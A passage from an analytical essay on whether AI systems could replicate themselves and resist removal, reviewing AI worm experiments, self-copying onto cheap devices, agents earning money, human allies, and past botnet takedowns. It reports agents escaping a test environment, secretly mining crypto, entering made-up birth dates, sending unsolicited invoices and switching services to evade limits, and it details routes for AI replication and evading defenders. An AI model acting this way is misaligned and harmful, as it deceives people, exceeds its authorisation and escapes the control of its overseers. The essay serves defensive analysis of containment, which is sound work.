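*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study led from the University of Toronto, had many more targets and much longer runs. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, around an unmodified open-weight model small enough for one graphics processor (GPU). They released it into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, in 15 runs of seven days each. The worm spread to 20.4 machines on average, or 61.8% of the network, and reached a seventh generation of copies in two runs.

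Most individual attacks failed. Of 954 attempts, 785 identified the flaw in the target, 346 gained full control of the machine and 306 ended with a new copy running on it. The worm still eventually took more than half of the network because several copies were active at once, and machines that withstood one copy were later attacked by another. Measuring single attempts would have given a success rate of about one in three, but would not have shown how far the worm would spread.

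In the birth-death model, a population grows exponentially when copies are made faster than they are removed. The worm instead spread roughly linearly at first, then slowed as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect. Exponential growth needs a steady supply of new targets, which a network of 33 machines cannot provide.

The worm is designed to run on stolen compute. When it takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs the AI model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to it. An additional infection therefore costs the attacker nothing, and there is no account that an AI company could close. In the model from the previous section, a running copy needed money to obtain more servers, but this worm does not.

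But the main experiment did not test that design in full. Guan and colleagues had too few GPUs to run all their networks in parallel, so a shared pool of GPUs in the laboratory ran the model throughout. They tested separately whether the worm could set up the model on a GPU it had taken, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Both parts of the process worked separately, but the published runs do not show a worm running for a week entirely on machines it had captured. The researchers also gave the worm purpose-built tools for packaging and starting new copies, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

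Guan and colleagues also write that surviving copies can retake cleaned-up machines. That would be reacquisition in the strict sense, but nobody cleaned up any machines during the runs. They add that the worm would keep functioning if any subset of the infected machines were disabled. This seems too strong, because copies without a GPU cannot run the model themselves, and they would have no model to query if defenders removed every machine running it. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, so those five would be far easier to find than all the infected machines.

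### Running on cheap devices

Servers with GPUs are expensive, and their owners tend to look after them. Anthropic's researchers therefore investigated whether an AI system could spread without such servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their post of 12 October reports several separate experiments, which press coverage sometimes conflated.

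One experiment tested only hardware. The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, because no single box had enough memory. The model generated 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. Humans connected the boxes, so the experiment showed that such hardware can run a model but involved no replication.

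Another experiment tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types tested. This ability could give an AI system a much wider choice of machines than ordinary malware, which works only on the devices its author had in mind.

The replication test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed an AI worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself across and get a model working on each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The researchers call the results an upper bound because they had left the entry point on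 each device without a password.

GLM-5.2 could replicate from start to finish, but it is too large to be a realistic candidate for spreading in this way. Zhou and Freeman expect the models that do spread to have 30 billion parameters or fewer, which might fit on cheap devices. Models of that size could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence, so they could not yet replicate from start to finish. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past progress and estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. In Saxton's account, the researchers accept that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

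Small models can also improve without better weights. In one test, each generation of copies could read notes that its predecessors had written. Nolan reports that the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. A success rate measured on a first generation may therefore be lower than the rate its successors achieve.

Saxton ran a later, much smaller test on 20 October. He put a Gemma model with one billion parameters on the small computer that controls some of his lights, and gave it six prompts. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read. It followed three simple rules, but when he asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced a command to switch one on. A version with four billion parameters would not fit alongside the computer's other work. The test covered one device on one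 evening and involved no copying, so it cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's projection. It does illustrate the same trade-off, since the model that fitted was not reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to double in number every few days. Suppose it doubles every three days. To stop it from growing, defenders would have to remove infected devices at a rate of about 0.23 per day, or roughly one in five daily. If they did nothing, and the supply of vulnerable devices held out, a single copy could become two million in about two months. If it doubled once a week instead, reaching two million would take about five months, and a removal rate of 0.10 per day would be enough to hold it steady.

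Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes, had roughly two million devices. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a replicator of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. This does not show whether such a slow system would be dangerous. Anthropic wants people to make devices harder to infect, but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026). If Anthropic is right, defenders should not count on being able to delete every copy.

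### What the tests made easy

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to Anthropic's conclusions. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no login. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and even then had not demonstrated what its headline described.

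The point about instructions matters less if the concern is a system that would try to spread without being told to, or a criminal who releases one. The point about soft targets applies to nearly all of this work. Palisade's web applications each had one simple flaw and no defensive layers, and they exposed login details in a way that real applications rarely do. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one usable flaw, and none ran software to detect or block an attack.

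Guan and colleagues partly answer the complaint. Many of the flaws in their test were well-known ones from real software, and three became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published advisories, the worm gained full control of machines with these three flaws in 41 of 67 attempts. Air and colleagues also mention that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, found and used real vulnerabilities to escape from a closed test environment, though it did not copy any weights. These results make it hard to argue that AI systems can exploit only flaws that researchers have invented for them.

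None of this shows how an AI system would fare in a network where vulnerable machines are rare and defenders are watching. The Toronto figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of rarity alone. The worm gained a new machine about every eight hours on average. If one machine in 20 had a usable flaw, and the worm spent as long on the secure machines as on the others, it would gain one about every seven days. Defenders would then have far more time to respond, and the average of 19 failed attacks for each success might also set off alarms. A better model might spread considerably faster by recognising secure machines and moving on.

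Another objection is that model weights are so large that somebody should notice them being moved. Palisade's larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and sending it within an hour requires a steady quarter of a gigabit per second. Air and colleagues respond that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents used several different methods, so there was no single pattern to look for. This answer is reasonable for data centres but poor for homes, where Anthropic's team expects internet providers to be able to spot large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate. The team suggests that providers could quarantine the affected customers.

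Smaller files would help. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, and Saxton's model took up less than one gigabyte. The Toronto worm avoids most transfers because its copies on machines without a GPU carry no weights, but those copies produce a continuous stream of questions and answers instead. An agent that copies only its text files and rents a model from a provider has almost nothing to transfer, but it needs an account that the provider can close.

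Air and colleagues at Palisade thought that finding suitable hardware would probably be the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. Few servers on the public internet have a suitable GPU, and fewer still are also reachable and vulnerable. Since then, the worm study has shown that only some of the infected machines need a GPU, and Anthropic has shown that a model can run without one. Scarce hardware is therefore a weaker objection than it was in May 2026, although a system running on television boxes would have to use a less capable model and would think very slowly.

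The later studies do not answer all three objections for the same system. Large transfers attract little attention in data centres, but the machines there are comparatively well guarded. Household devices are easy to break into, but they cannot run the models that currently replicate well, and a large file would stand out on one. A small model that could reliably do what GLM-5.2 did would be much harder to contain, and Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026 amounts to predicting such a model.

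### The rules of the model that have support

The worked example used W for weights, C for compute, M for money and A for an ally. The table compares the example's rules, and some that the experiments suggest, with these results.

| Rule | Status in these experiments |
|---|---|
| W + C gives more W | Demonstrated repeatedly, mostly on undefended machines |
| W + C gives more C, with no money | Demonstrated by breaking into machines that researchers had made vulnerable |
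| W + C + M gives more C | Not tested from start to finish; RepliBench tested obtaining resources as a separate skill |
| W + C gives M | Not tested from start to finish |
| W + C gives A | Not tested |
| A + M gives C | Not tested |
| A gives W, and A gives C with no money | Demonstrated with an AI system as the ally, on researchers' instructions |

Adding server theft to the original five rules does not change the list of siphons, the sets that stay empty once emptied. A system can steal compute only if it already has some, so the smallest siphons are still {W}, {C, A} and {C, M}. Theft does let a system grow faster when defenders have frozen its money, because a copy that can break into servers does not have to earn anything first.

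The last row of the table depends on who counts as an ally. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on Anthropic's servers while it broke into a machine and installed a Qwen model there. If the Qwen model is the system that defenders want to remove, Opus 4.6 acted as its ally by providing both a new machine and a new copy of the weights. In a minority of runs, agents (most often Opus 4.6) chose to download the weights from the public site Hugging Face rather than copy them from the original server, so deleting every copy that the Qwen system had made would have achieved nothing in those cases.

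Adding these two abilities to the original five rules leaves {C, A} and {W, A} as the smallest siphons. These are the same siphons as when a human ally donates money and downloads published weights, so defenders would again have to remove the ally as well. But researchers told Opus 4.6 to install the Qwen model, and the experiment provides no evidence that one AI system can persuade another to help it. Anthropic could also have ended the assistance by closing the account Opus 4.6 was running through.

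In every replication experiment described here, at least one copy of an AI system kept running throughout, either the system being copied or one doing the copying. Even the Shanghai process, which kept removing instances, left the agent running long enough to respond. The results are good evidence that a system which survives a shutdown attempt in one place can rebuild in others. They provide almost no evidence about a system that has lost every running copy and has only a wallet and a human ally left. To test that case, researchers would have to delete all the copies and see whether the money and the ally were enough to bring one back.

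## Money and allies: how lost compute can be bought or given back

An AI system that can't break into servers, or that defenders have removed from the machines it took over, needs money to rent compute or an ally to provide it. Several companies and hobbyists have recently given AI agents real money and published what happened to the money.

### Earning enough to keep running

Qu and colleagues, who defined the self-sovereign agent by four properties, describe the route through money as a loop. The agent sells work or goods online and receives the payment in a wallet it controls. It spends the money on servers and on inference, the running of the model itself, and can then go on selling. Once it has saved enough for another server, it can start a copy there, and that copy can earn for itself. The loop pays for itself if the expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers the costs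 over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are those of inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

An agent that earns less than it spends can keep running until its savings run out, so $300 lasts a month at a deficit of $10 a day. Qu and colleagues add that an agent could cover its costs with one narrow line of work or with occasional profits. Defenders who cut off a system's income may therefore wait a long time for it to stop, whereas a host that closes the system's account stops the copy there the same day.

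### What agents have earned so far

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models each received a computer, $300 in a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and sold nothing. One model paused itself for more than 40 hours. The models spent about $360 from their accounts, but the lab paid about $2,800 for inference, or roughly $133 per model per day. A model that had to pay that bill itself would have used up its $300 in just over two days.

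Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that newer models ran at a loss. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five each, with $1,000 in starting capital per business. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Although it sold nothing, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little on advertising. Every sale came through Google's advertising service, so Google could have cut off all 15 businesses' income by closing their advertising accounts.

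Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, also put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. The café lost money, partly because of setup costs.

Two longer experiments come from individuals and are less reliable. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself* is a developer's funding pitch about an agent that had to earn enough to cover its own costs for a month. samiopenlife's *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned* describes an agent with an inference budget of $30 a day.

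| Experiment | Duration | Revenue | Costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents, Bottleneck Labs | 72 hours | $0 | about $3,160 | 0% |
| 15 businesses, Andon Labs | 77 hours | $826 | about $3,570, without compute | at most 23% |
| Café, Landymore | about a month | $5,700 | over $16,000 | at most 36% |
| One agent, Manifund | one month | $1.11 | about $300 for the server | 0.4% |
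| One agent, samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | $2,370 | 2% |

None of these agents came close to breaking even. In the worked example, a running copy produced money, but in these experiments a copy cost more to run than it earned, so any system that relied on such earnings would eventually run out of money.

The agent in the Manifund pitch seems to have found it harder to find customers than to do the work. It submitted work for 50 bounties, which are tasks with a posted reward. Nobody rejected any of the work, and the agent came first twice, once against 128 people. But it never sold anything to a customer, and a month's earnings would have paid for less than three hours of its server. By contrast, in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500.

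The gap between revenue and costs could still close quickly, because lower costs narrow it as much as higher revenue does. Qu and colleagues mention one recent model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That income would have covered the model's weekly cost of about $168. The two figures come from different systems, and the income is one user's claim on LinkedIn, but they suggest that a cheap model that happens to find a profitable niche might break even.

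Crime could also close the gap. Andon Labs prohibited its agents from contacting strangers, but a misaligned system might ignore that rule. In the Bottleneck Labs test, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, averaging $247 each, for work they had not ordered. The lab voided them all, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. Two average payments would have more than covered the roughly $400 that each agent's inference cost over the three days. The victims might have demanded refunds, but by then the agent could have spent the money on server time.

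An AI system that mined cryptocurrency would not need customers to earn money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent tried this without authorisation while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training it.

### Where defenders can cut the loop

Identity checks are the first obstacle, because most ways of receiving or spending money require an account, and models could not reliably pass these checks in early 2026. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the site of a company run by an AI, but a human had to open the company's bank-side accounts because an AI legally can't. Model providers have also begun to check identity. *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy now lets it demand a government-issued document "in certain circumstances".

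Weak identity checks stop only the models that are unwilling to lie. In Andon Labs' test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. A provider that asks for a passport won't accept a made-up date, but it will probably accept an ally's real passport. Strict checks therefore make a system more dependent on human allies, whom investigators can look for.

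Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold and send money without passing an identity check. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable the wallet at the level of the underlying system. Some companies already accept cryptocurrency for inference and servers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earns and spends in cryptocurrency may never need to make that exchange.

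Even so, companies can freeze much of the money that agents are likely to hold. New payment systems for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar. The issuers Circle and Tether freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. The wallet in the Manifund experiment held Circle's token, so Circle could have frozen its balance. A system could instead hold bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, but bitcoin's changing price would make budgeting for rent harder.

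It also matters how copies share their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- All copies use a single shared wallet, so the developer can stop them from operating or replicating by withdrawing the funds.
- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns.
- Each copy has its own wallet but passes part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer.

The shared wallet is a weakness because a single failure can affect everything that depends on it. Qu and colleagues expect the first and third arrangements to appear before fully separate wallets, because developers can profit from them. Defenders who find the developer of such a system may therefore be able to cut off some or all of its money.

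Cutting off an AI system's hosting is the most direct intervention, but Allen and colleagues describe marketplaces, such as Akash and io.net, that rent out machines belonging to many independent owners around the world. Each owner can switch off their own machine, but defenders trying to remove a system from the whole network might have to contact the owners one by one.

Companies that act separately can push an agent from one service to the next. When Qwen 3.8 reached the limit on its first email service, it subscribed to another, which blocked it after 113 messages. It then began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, partly because Stripe emails each customer automatically. Grok 4.5 did the same when it reached its email limit. Both agents stopped only when Bottleneck Labs halted their runs.

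The agent in samiopenlife's account fared worse. All five of its ways of earning failed within 40 days because of suspended accounts, an access key that no longer worked, rejected bids and a lack of demand. It still kept running for another 39 days because its daily budget continued.

### Money that nobody is left to spend

If defenders remove every running copy, money in a wallet cannot buy compute by itself, because somebody has to use the key to sign a payment and then set up a server. Every rule in the worked example that used money therefore also needed a running copy or an ally.

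Automatic arrangements can replace money or allies for a while. Many hosting contracts renew themselves and charge the card on file, and many servers restart a program whenever it stops. If defenders stop an AI system's program but leave the contract and the restart setting in place, the system may return within seconds. Defenders can prevent this by cancelling the contract, if they know it exists.

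A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, would be harder to cancel. Allen and colleagues explain that blockchains are designed to stay available even when some of the participants running them are hostile. A system could in theory leave money in such a contract to reward anyone who restarted a copy of it. The contract would need an outside service, called an oracle, to report that a copy was running. An oracle can guarantee which source its data came from but not that the data is true, so people could try to claim the reward without restarting anything. The oracle's operators might also refuse to help, and even an honest helper would need to find a surviving copy of the weights.

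### Agents made of text

Some agents can replicate without any weights of their own. An agent built with OpenClaw, a free framework that became popular in early 2026, consists of software that anyone can download and a few text files containing the agent's personality, instructions and memory. It sends prompts to a commercial model over the internet and acts on the responses. An agent of this kind that copies its files to another server and starts a new instance there is a personality self-replicator.

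The files take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth the size of the larger model that Palisade's agents copied, and uploading them takes about a second. The new server needs no GPU, and some hosts offer small servers for free. Current models can manage the technical steps, so money and accounts are the main obstacles. A copy can also rewrite its own files, and versions better at finding hosts and funds would tend to become more common.

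Defenders would have little hope of deleting every copy of such small files, but they would not need to, because each running copy also needs access to a model, and a few companies provide the most capable ones. In early 2026, Anthropic changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools stopped working with Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Anthropic then banned third-party agents in general on 4 April, citing strain on its infrastructure. An estimated 135,000 OpenClaw instances were running at the time, though not necessarily all on Claude.

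Governments can cause the same kind of failure. Pearl reports in *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing it, to comply with a US export-control directive. Any agents that ran only on that model would have lost it at the same time.

An agent whose model stops responding can't work out what to do next, because the model did all of its reasoning. It can recover only if somebody has prepared a fallback, such as a list of other models that the framework tries in turn. OpenRouter and similar services make this easier. OpenRouter gives access to many models through one account and accepts cryptocurrency. But an agent that reaches every model through OpenRouter depends on OpenRouter instead.

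Capable open-weight models reduce the weakness much further. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and an agent with enough money can rent a GPU and run it without a model provider's permission. The open-weight GLM-5.2 ranks sixth in Vending-Bench 2, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so an agent that switched to it would be less capable but probably still useful. It would also have to pay for more powerful hardware and would again depend on a large file of weights, although anyone can download that file.

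### Users who brought a model back

People can also get a system restored by persuading those who removed it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users filled an online question session with complaints, and that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some of these customers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

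Users got this revocation reversed by putting pressure on OpenAI, which had made the decision. OpenAI had the weights throughout and could have refused, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned the reversal. The ally in the worked example would have rented servers or recovered files instead, and no rule in that example allows for pressure on the company.

OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* describes renewed anger, and Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* describes users in mourning, but this time the retirement went ahead. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Users also had six more months to adjust, and OpenAI had built features they liked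 into newer models. Either might explain why the protest was less effective. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid programming interface.

Writers on online forums have described "spiral personas", chatbot personalities that users pass on to other users. These personas can't copy themselves, so a person has to start each new one. It is hard to tell how much of the personality comes from the model and how much from the user. Retiring one model may not end such a persona if its users can recreate it with another.

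### Willing, paid, deceived and dependent allies

These examples involve people who helped for quite different reasons, and defenders would have to deal with each group differently.

Willing allies want the system to keep running, perhaps because they believe in it, feel attached to it or expect to profit. They could include developers who released an agent on purpose and criminals like the groups that have rebuilt one another's networks of hijacked computers. These allies are the hardest to remove because they may persist after a warning. If they can donate money and download published weights, no removal is final unless it includes them, as in the worked example. Defenders can try persuasion, legal threats or arrest, but new volunteers may take over.

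Paid allies work for money and may not care who the client is. Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn and gave the baristas instructions through a workplace messaging service. Qu and colleagues also mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can hire people for physical tasks. Payment can also be in kind, as when Qwen 3.8 persuaded a programmer in the Bottleneck Labs test to recommend its service publicly in return for a free audit of his software. Hosting companies and model providers are also paid allies, since they supply the system for a fee. Freezing a system's money should remove most paid allies, though some may carry on until the next bill or payday.

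Deceived allies would stop helping if they knew the truth, so defenders only have to find them and tell them. Finding them may be slow because they have no reason to report anything. But the more people a system approaches, the more likely somebody is to become suspicious. Grok 4.5 collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them offers to rewrite their résumés. One recipient, who was getting about three emails a day, asked on the same forum whether others were getting them.

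Dependent allies have built their work or habits around a system and resist losing it, even if they have no loyalty to it. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a startup called Legion, which sells AI software to lawyers, sued the US government. Pearl quotes Legion's complaint that each day without the model was disrupting its product and eroding its ability to survive. Defenders can win over such allies by offering an adequate substitute and time to switch. They need to prepare this in advance, because a company that loses a dangerous system overnight has a strong reason to campaign for its return.

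One person can belong to several of these groups. The accountant in the opening example is both deceived and paid. If an investigator reveals who the client is, the deception ends, but an accountant who badly needs the fee might keep sending the invoices.

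## What happened when botnets were taken down

Botnet takedowns are the best-documented cases of defenders taking holdings away from an opponent who tries to regain them. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The infected computers contact command servers for instructions, such as to send spam or install more malicious software (malware). Defenders can target the servers, the infected computers, the connection between them, or the people running the botnet.

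### TrickBot after losing 94% of its servers

In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners tried to disable TrickBot, a botnet that spread ransomware, before the US presidential election. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company disabled 62 of the 69 core servers it had identified. The other seven were hijacked internet-connected devices, which took longer to clean. The operators then tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. By 18 October, 120 of the 128 known servers (94%) were down.

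Defenders were removing servers about as fast as the operators added them. They could find a new server, work out the legal basis for acting and disable it in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from them. The operators were short of servers and tried to get a rival gang to distribute their malware. But Microsoft had committed to this pace only until election day, 3 November.

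Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in roughly the 11 months after the takedown. TrickBot topped their list of the most common malware in May, June and September 2021. They concluded that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down. The takedown had targeted servers, so TrickBot's operators still had their code, many infected computers and other gangs willing to work with them.

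### Emotet and the ally that brought it back

Emotet began as malware for stealing bank logins and grew into a service that broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names TrickBot's operators among those who benefited. In January 2021, police from several countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers from the inside.

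Police also took the infected machines away from Emotet's operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the number of machines at about 1.6 million. Police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update and which cut them off from the operators. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) adds that the authorities arrested two people, and that German police used the same infrastructure on 25 April to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines. ASIS International quotes a researcher who took part in the operation as saying that they had taken all the backups and that recovery would be "very hard".

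On the evening of 14 November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot tried to download a new version of Emotet, compiled about 35 minutes earlier, according to cyber.wtf (2021), a blog run by a subsidiary of the security company G DATA. G DATA (2021) concluded that Emotet's own botnet had apparently gone for good and that the new one was using TrickBot's infrastructure. At first the operators sent no spam of their own and relied on TrickBot to get onto computers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who track Emotet, told The Record that TrickBot had installed Emotet before and that they knew it could bring Emotet back.

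Lumen's *Emotet Redux* (2022) found that the command servers were back in November but the number of infected machines did not start to climb until mid-January. By early March, Lumen had counted about 130,000 machines in 179 countries. That is 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, although the earlier count covered more than nine months and the later one less than four. Ladutska and colleagues measured activity rather than machines, and put it at 50% or more of the January 2021 level within weeks of the return.

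In the worked example, an ally could replace servers defenders had seized. TrickBot did this for Emotet and also supplied a first set of infected machines. Emotet had earlier helped to build TrickBot by installing it on computers Emotet had broken into, and the police file did not remove other malware from those computers. Some of the machines that revived Emotet may therefore have been ones it had originally infected. Other gangs also had a reason to want Emotet back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought its return was greatly influenced by the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that had used Emotet in its attacks.

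### Gameover Zeus and the loss of every channel

Gameover Zeus stole bank logins and caused losses of more than $100 million, by the FBI's estimate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* put its size at between 500,000 and one million computers. It was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected computers passed instructions to one another, so seizing a central server would not have stopped it. A computer that couldn't reach any others calculated a list of up to 1,000 web addresses a week and tried them in turn. The operators could calculate the same list, so they only had to register one of the addresses to regain contact.

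Starting on 30 May 2014, defenders took over both channels at once, using a method described in CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014). They worked out the formula behind the fallback addresses and redirected those addresses to their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. They also spread a false list of neighbours through the network so that infected computers would connect only to the defenders. At the same time, they took the operators' systems offline, because the operators might otherwise have regained control within the first few hours. Lincoln Daily News reported that Ukrainian authorities had already seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk on 7 May.

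The operators of Gameover Zeus never regained control of the network, although most of its computers were still infected in July. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* stated that month that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the court-approved substitute server.

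The operators were still free, although US prosecutors had charged one alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, who lived in Russia. On 10 July, six weeks after the operation began, a new version of the malware appeared. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* traced it to spam from another botnet, Cutwail, and found its command servers behind a third botnet that a different group rented out. The researchers took over one of the new version's web addresses, and 177 infected computers contacted it within 12 hours. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reported steady growth until 25 July. The other botnets had helped the operators restart but had not replaced the machines they lost, and Vigilance Security Magazine later described the new variants as a fraction of the size of the original.

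### Glupteba and a channel that nobody can delete

The Glupteba botnet infected Windows computers to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. In December 2021, Google announced that it had worked with hosting companies to take down the botnet's servers. Over the previous year, the company had also closed 1,183 Google accounts and removed about 63 million Google documents that spread the malware, according to Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*.

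The operators had prepared a backup on the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin transactions. If the usual servers did not respond, an infected computer looked up the latest transaction from certain Bitcoin wallets, decrypted a web address hidden in it and connected to that address. Defenders could block the address, but the operators could post another. Nobody can delete an entry from the blockchain, and defenders could not post false addresses without the wallets' secret keys. Google expected the operators to try to regain control through this channel.

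A new Glupteba campaign began in June 2022. The security company Nozomi Networks traced it through the blockchain, which defenders can read as easily as infected computers can. The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022) reports that the operators were using ten times as many command servers hidden on the Tor anonymity network as in 2021.

Even so, about a year after the takedown, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported 78% fewer infected machines, although the operators had resumed work on some platforms that Google does not run. The operators could use the blockchain channel to reach machines that were still infected, but not those that owners had cleaned or replaced. They needed new victims to replace those machines, and they had long paid other criminals to install their malware. Palo Alto Networks described another widespread campaign that started in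 December 2022 and continued into 2023.

### Lumma Stealer and its customers

Lumma Stealer is malware that steals passwords and private files. Its developers rent it to other criminals, who find the victims. In May 2025, police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web addresses, including the login pages that customers used. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports the developer's claim that the main server was in a country where police could not confiscate it, so they broke in remotely and twice erased all its disks, including the backups.

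The takedown did little lasting damage. Recorded Future (2025) found that the group had rebuilt infrastructure within days and saw no sign in August that customers were leaving. Trend Micro saw the number of accounts under attack dip only slightly in May and return to its usual level between June and July. The operators also used the US company Cloudflare less and hosted more of their servers with Russian providers, which may be less responsive to police requests.

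Lumma's developers could tolerate losing contact with infected machines because their malware steals data soon after it is installed. They depended more on new victims, which customers and other malware supplied. Microsoft's *Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that DanaBot, a separate botnet, had been installing Lumma. Police dismantled DanaBot in the same month, but ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports that it was back by November with new servers and several cryptocurrency wallets.

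In autumn 2025, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Lumma's activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to rival products, according to Trend Micro. Activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October. CyberInsider's *LummaStealer returns using CastleLoader to bypass detection* later described Lumma as spreading worldwide again through another malware delivery program.

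### Takedowns in 2026

Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet, had been active since at least 2003. At its peak it gave its operators access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). On 31 August 2026, authorities in four countries and the security company CrowdStrike used Sality's peer-to-peer design to cut infected computers off from the operators. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, puts the number of computers at more than 15,000 and quotes a CrowdStrike researcher who called it the company's most complex takedown. The operation also targeted supporting web addresses, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the longer job of cleaning the machines was only beginning.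 Three months after the operation, it is too early to judge the result, since Emotet took almost ten months to reappear.

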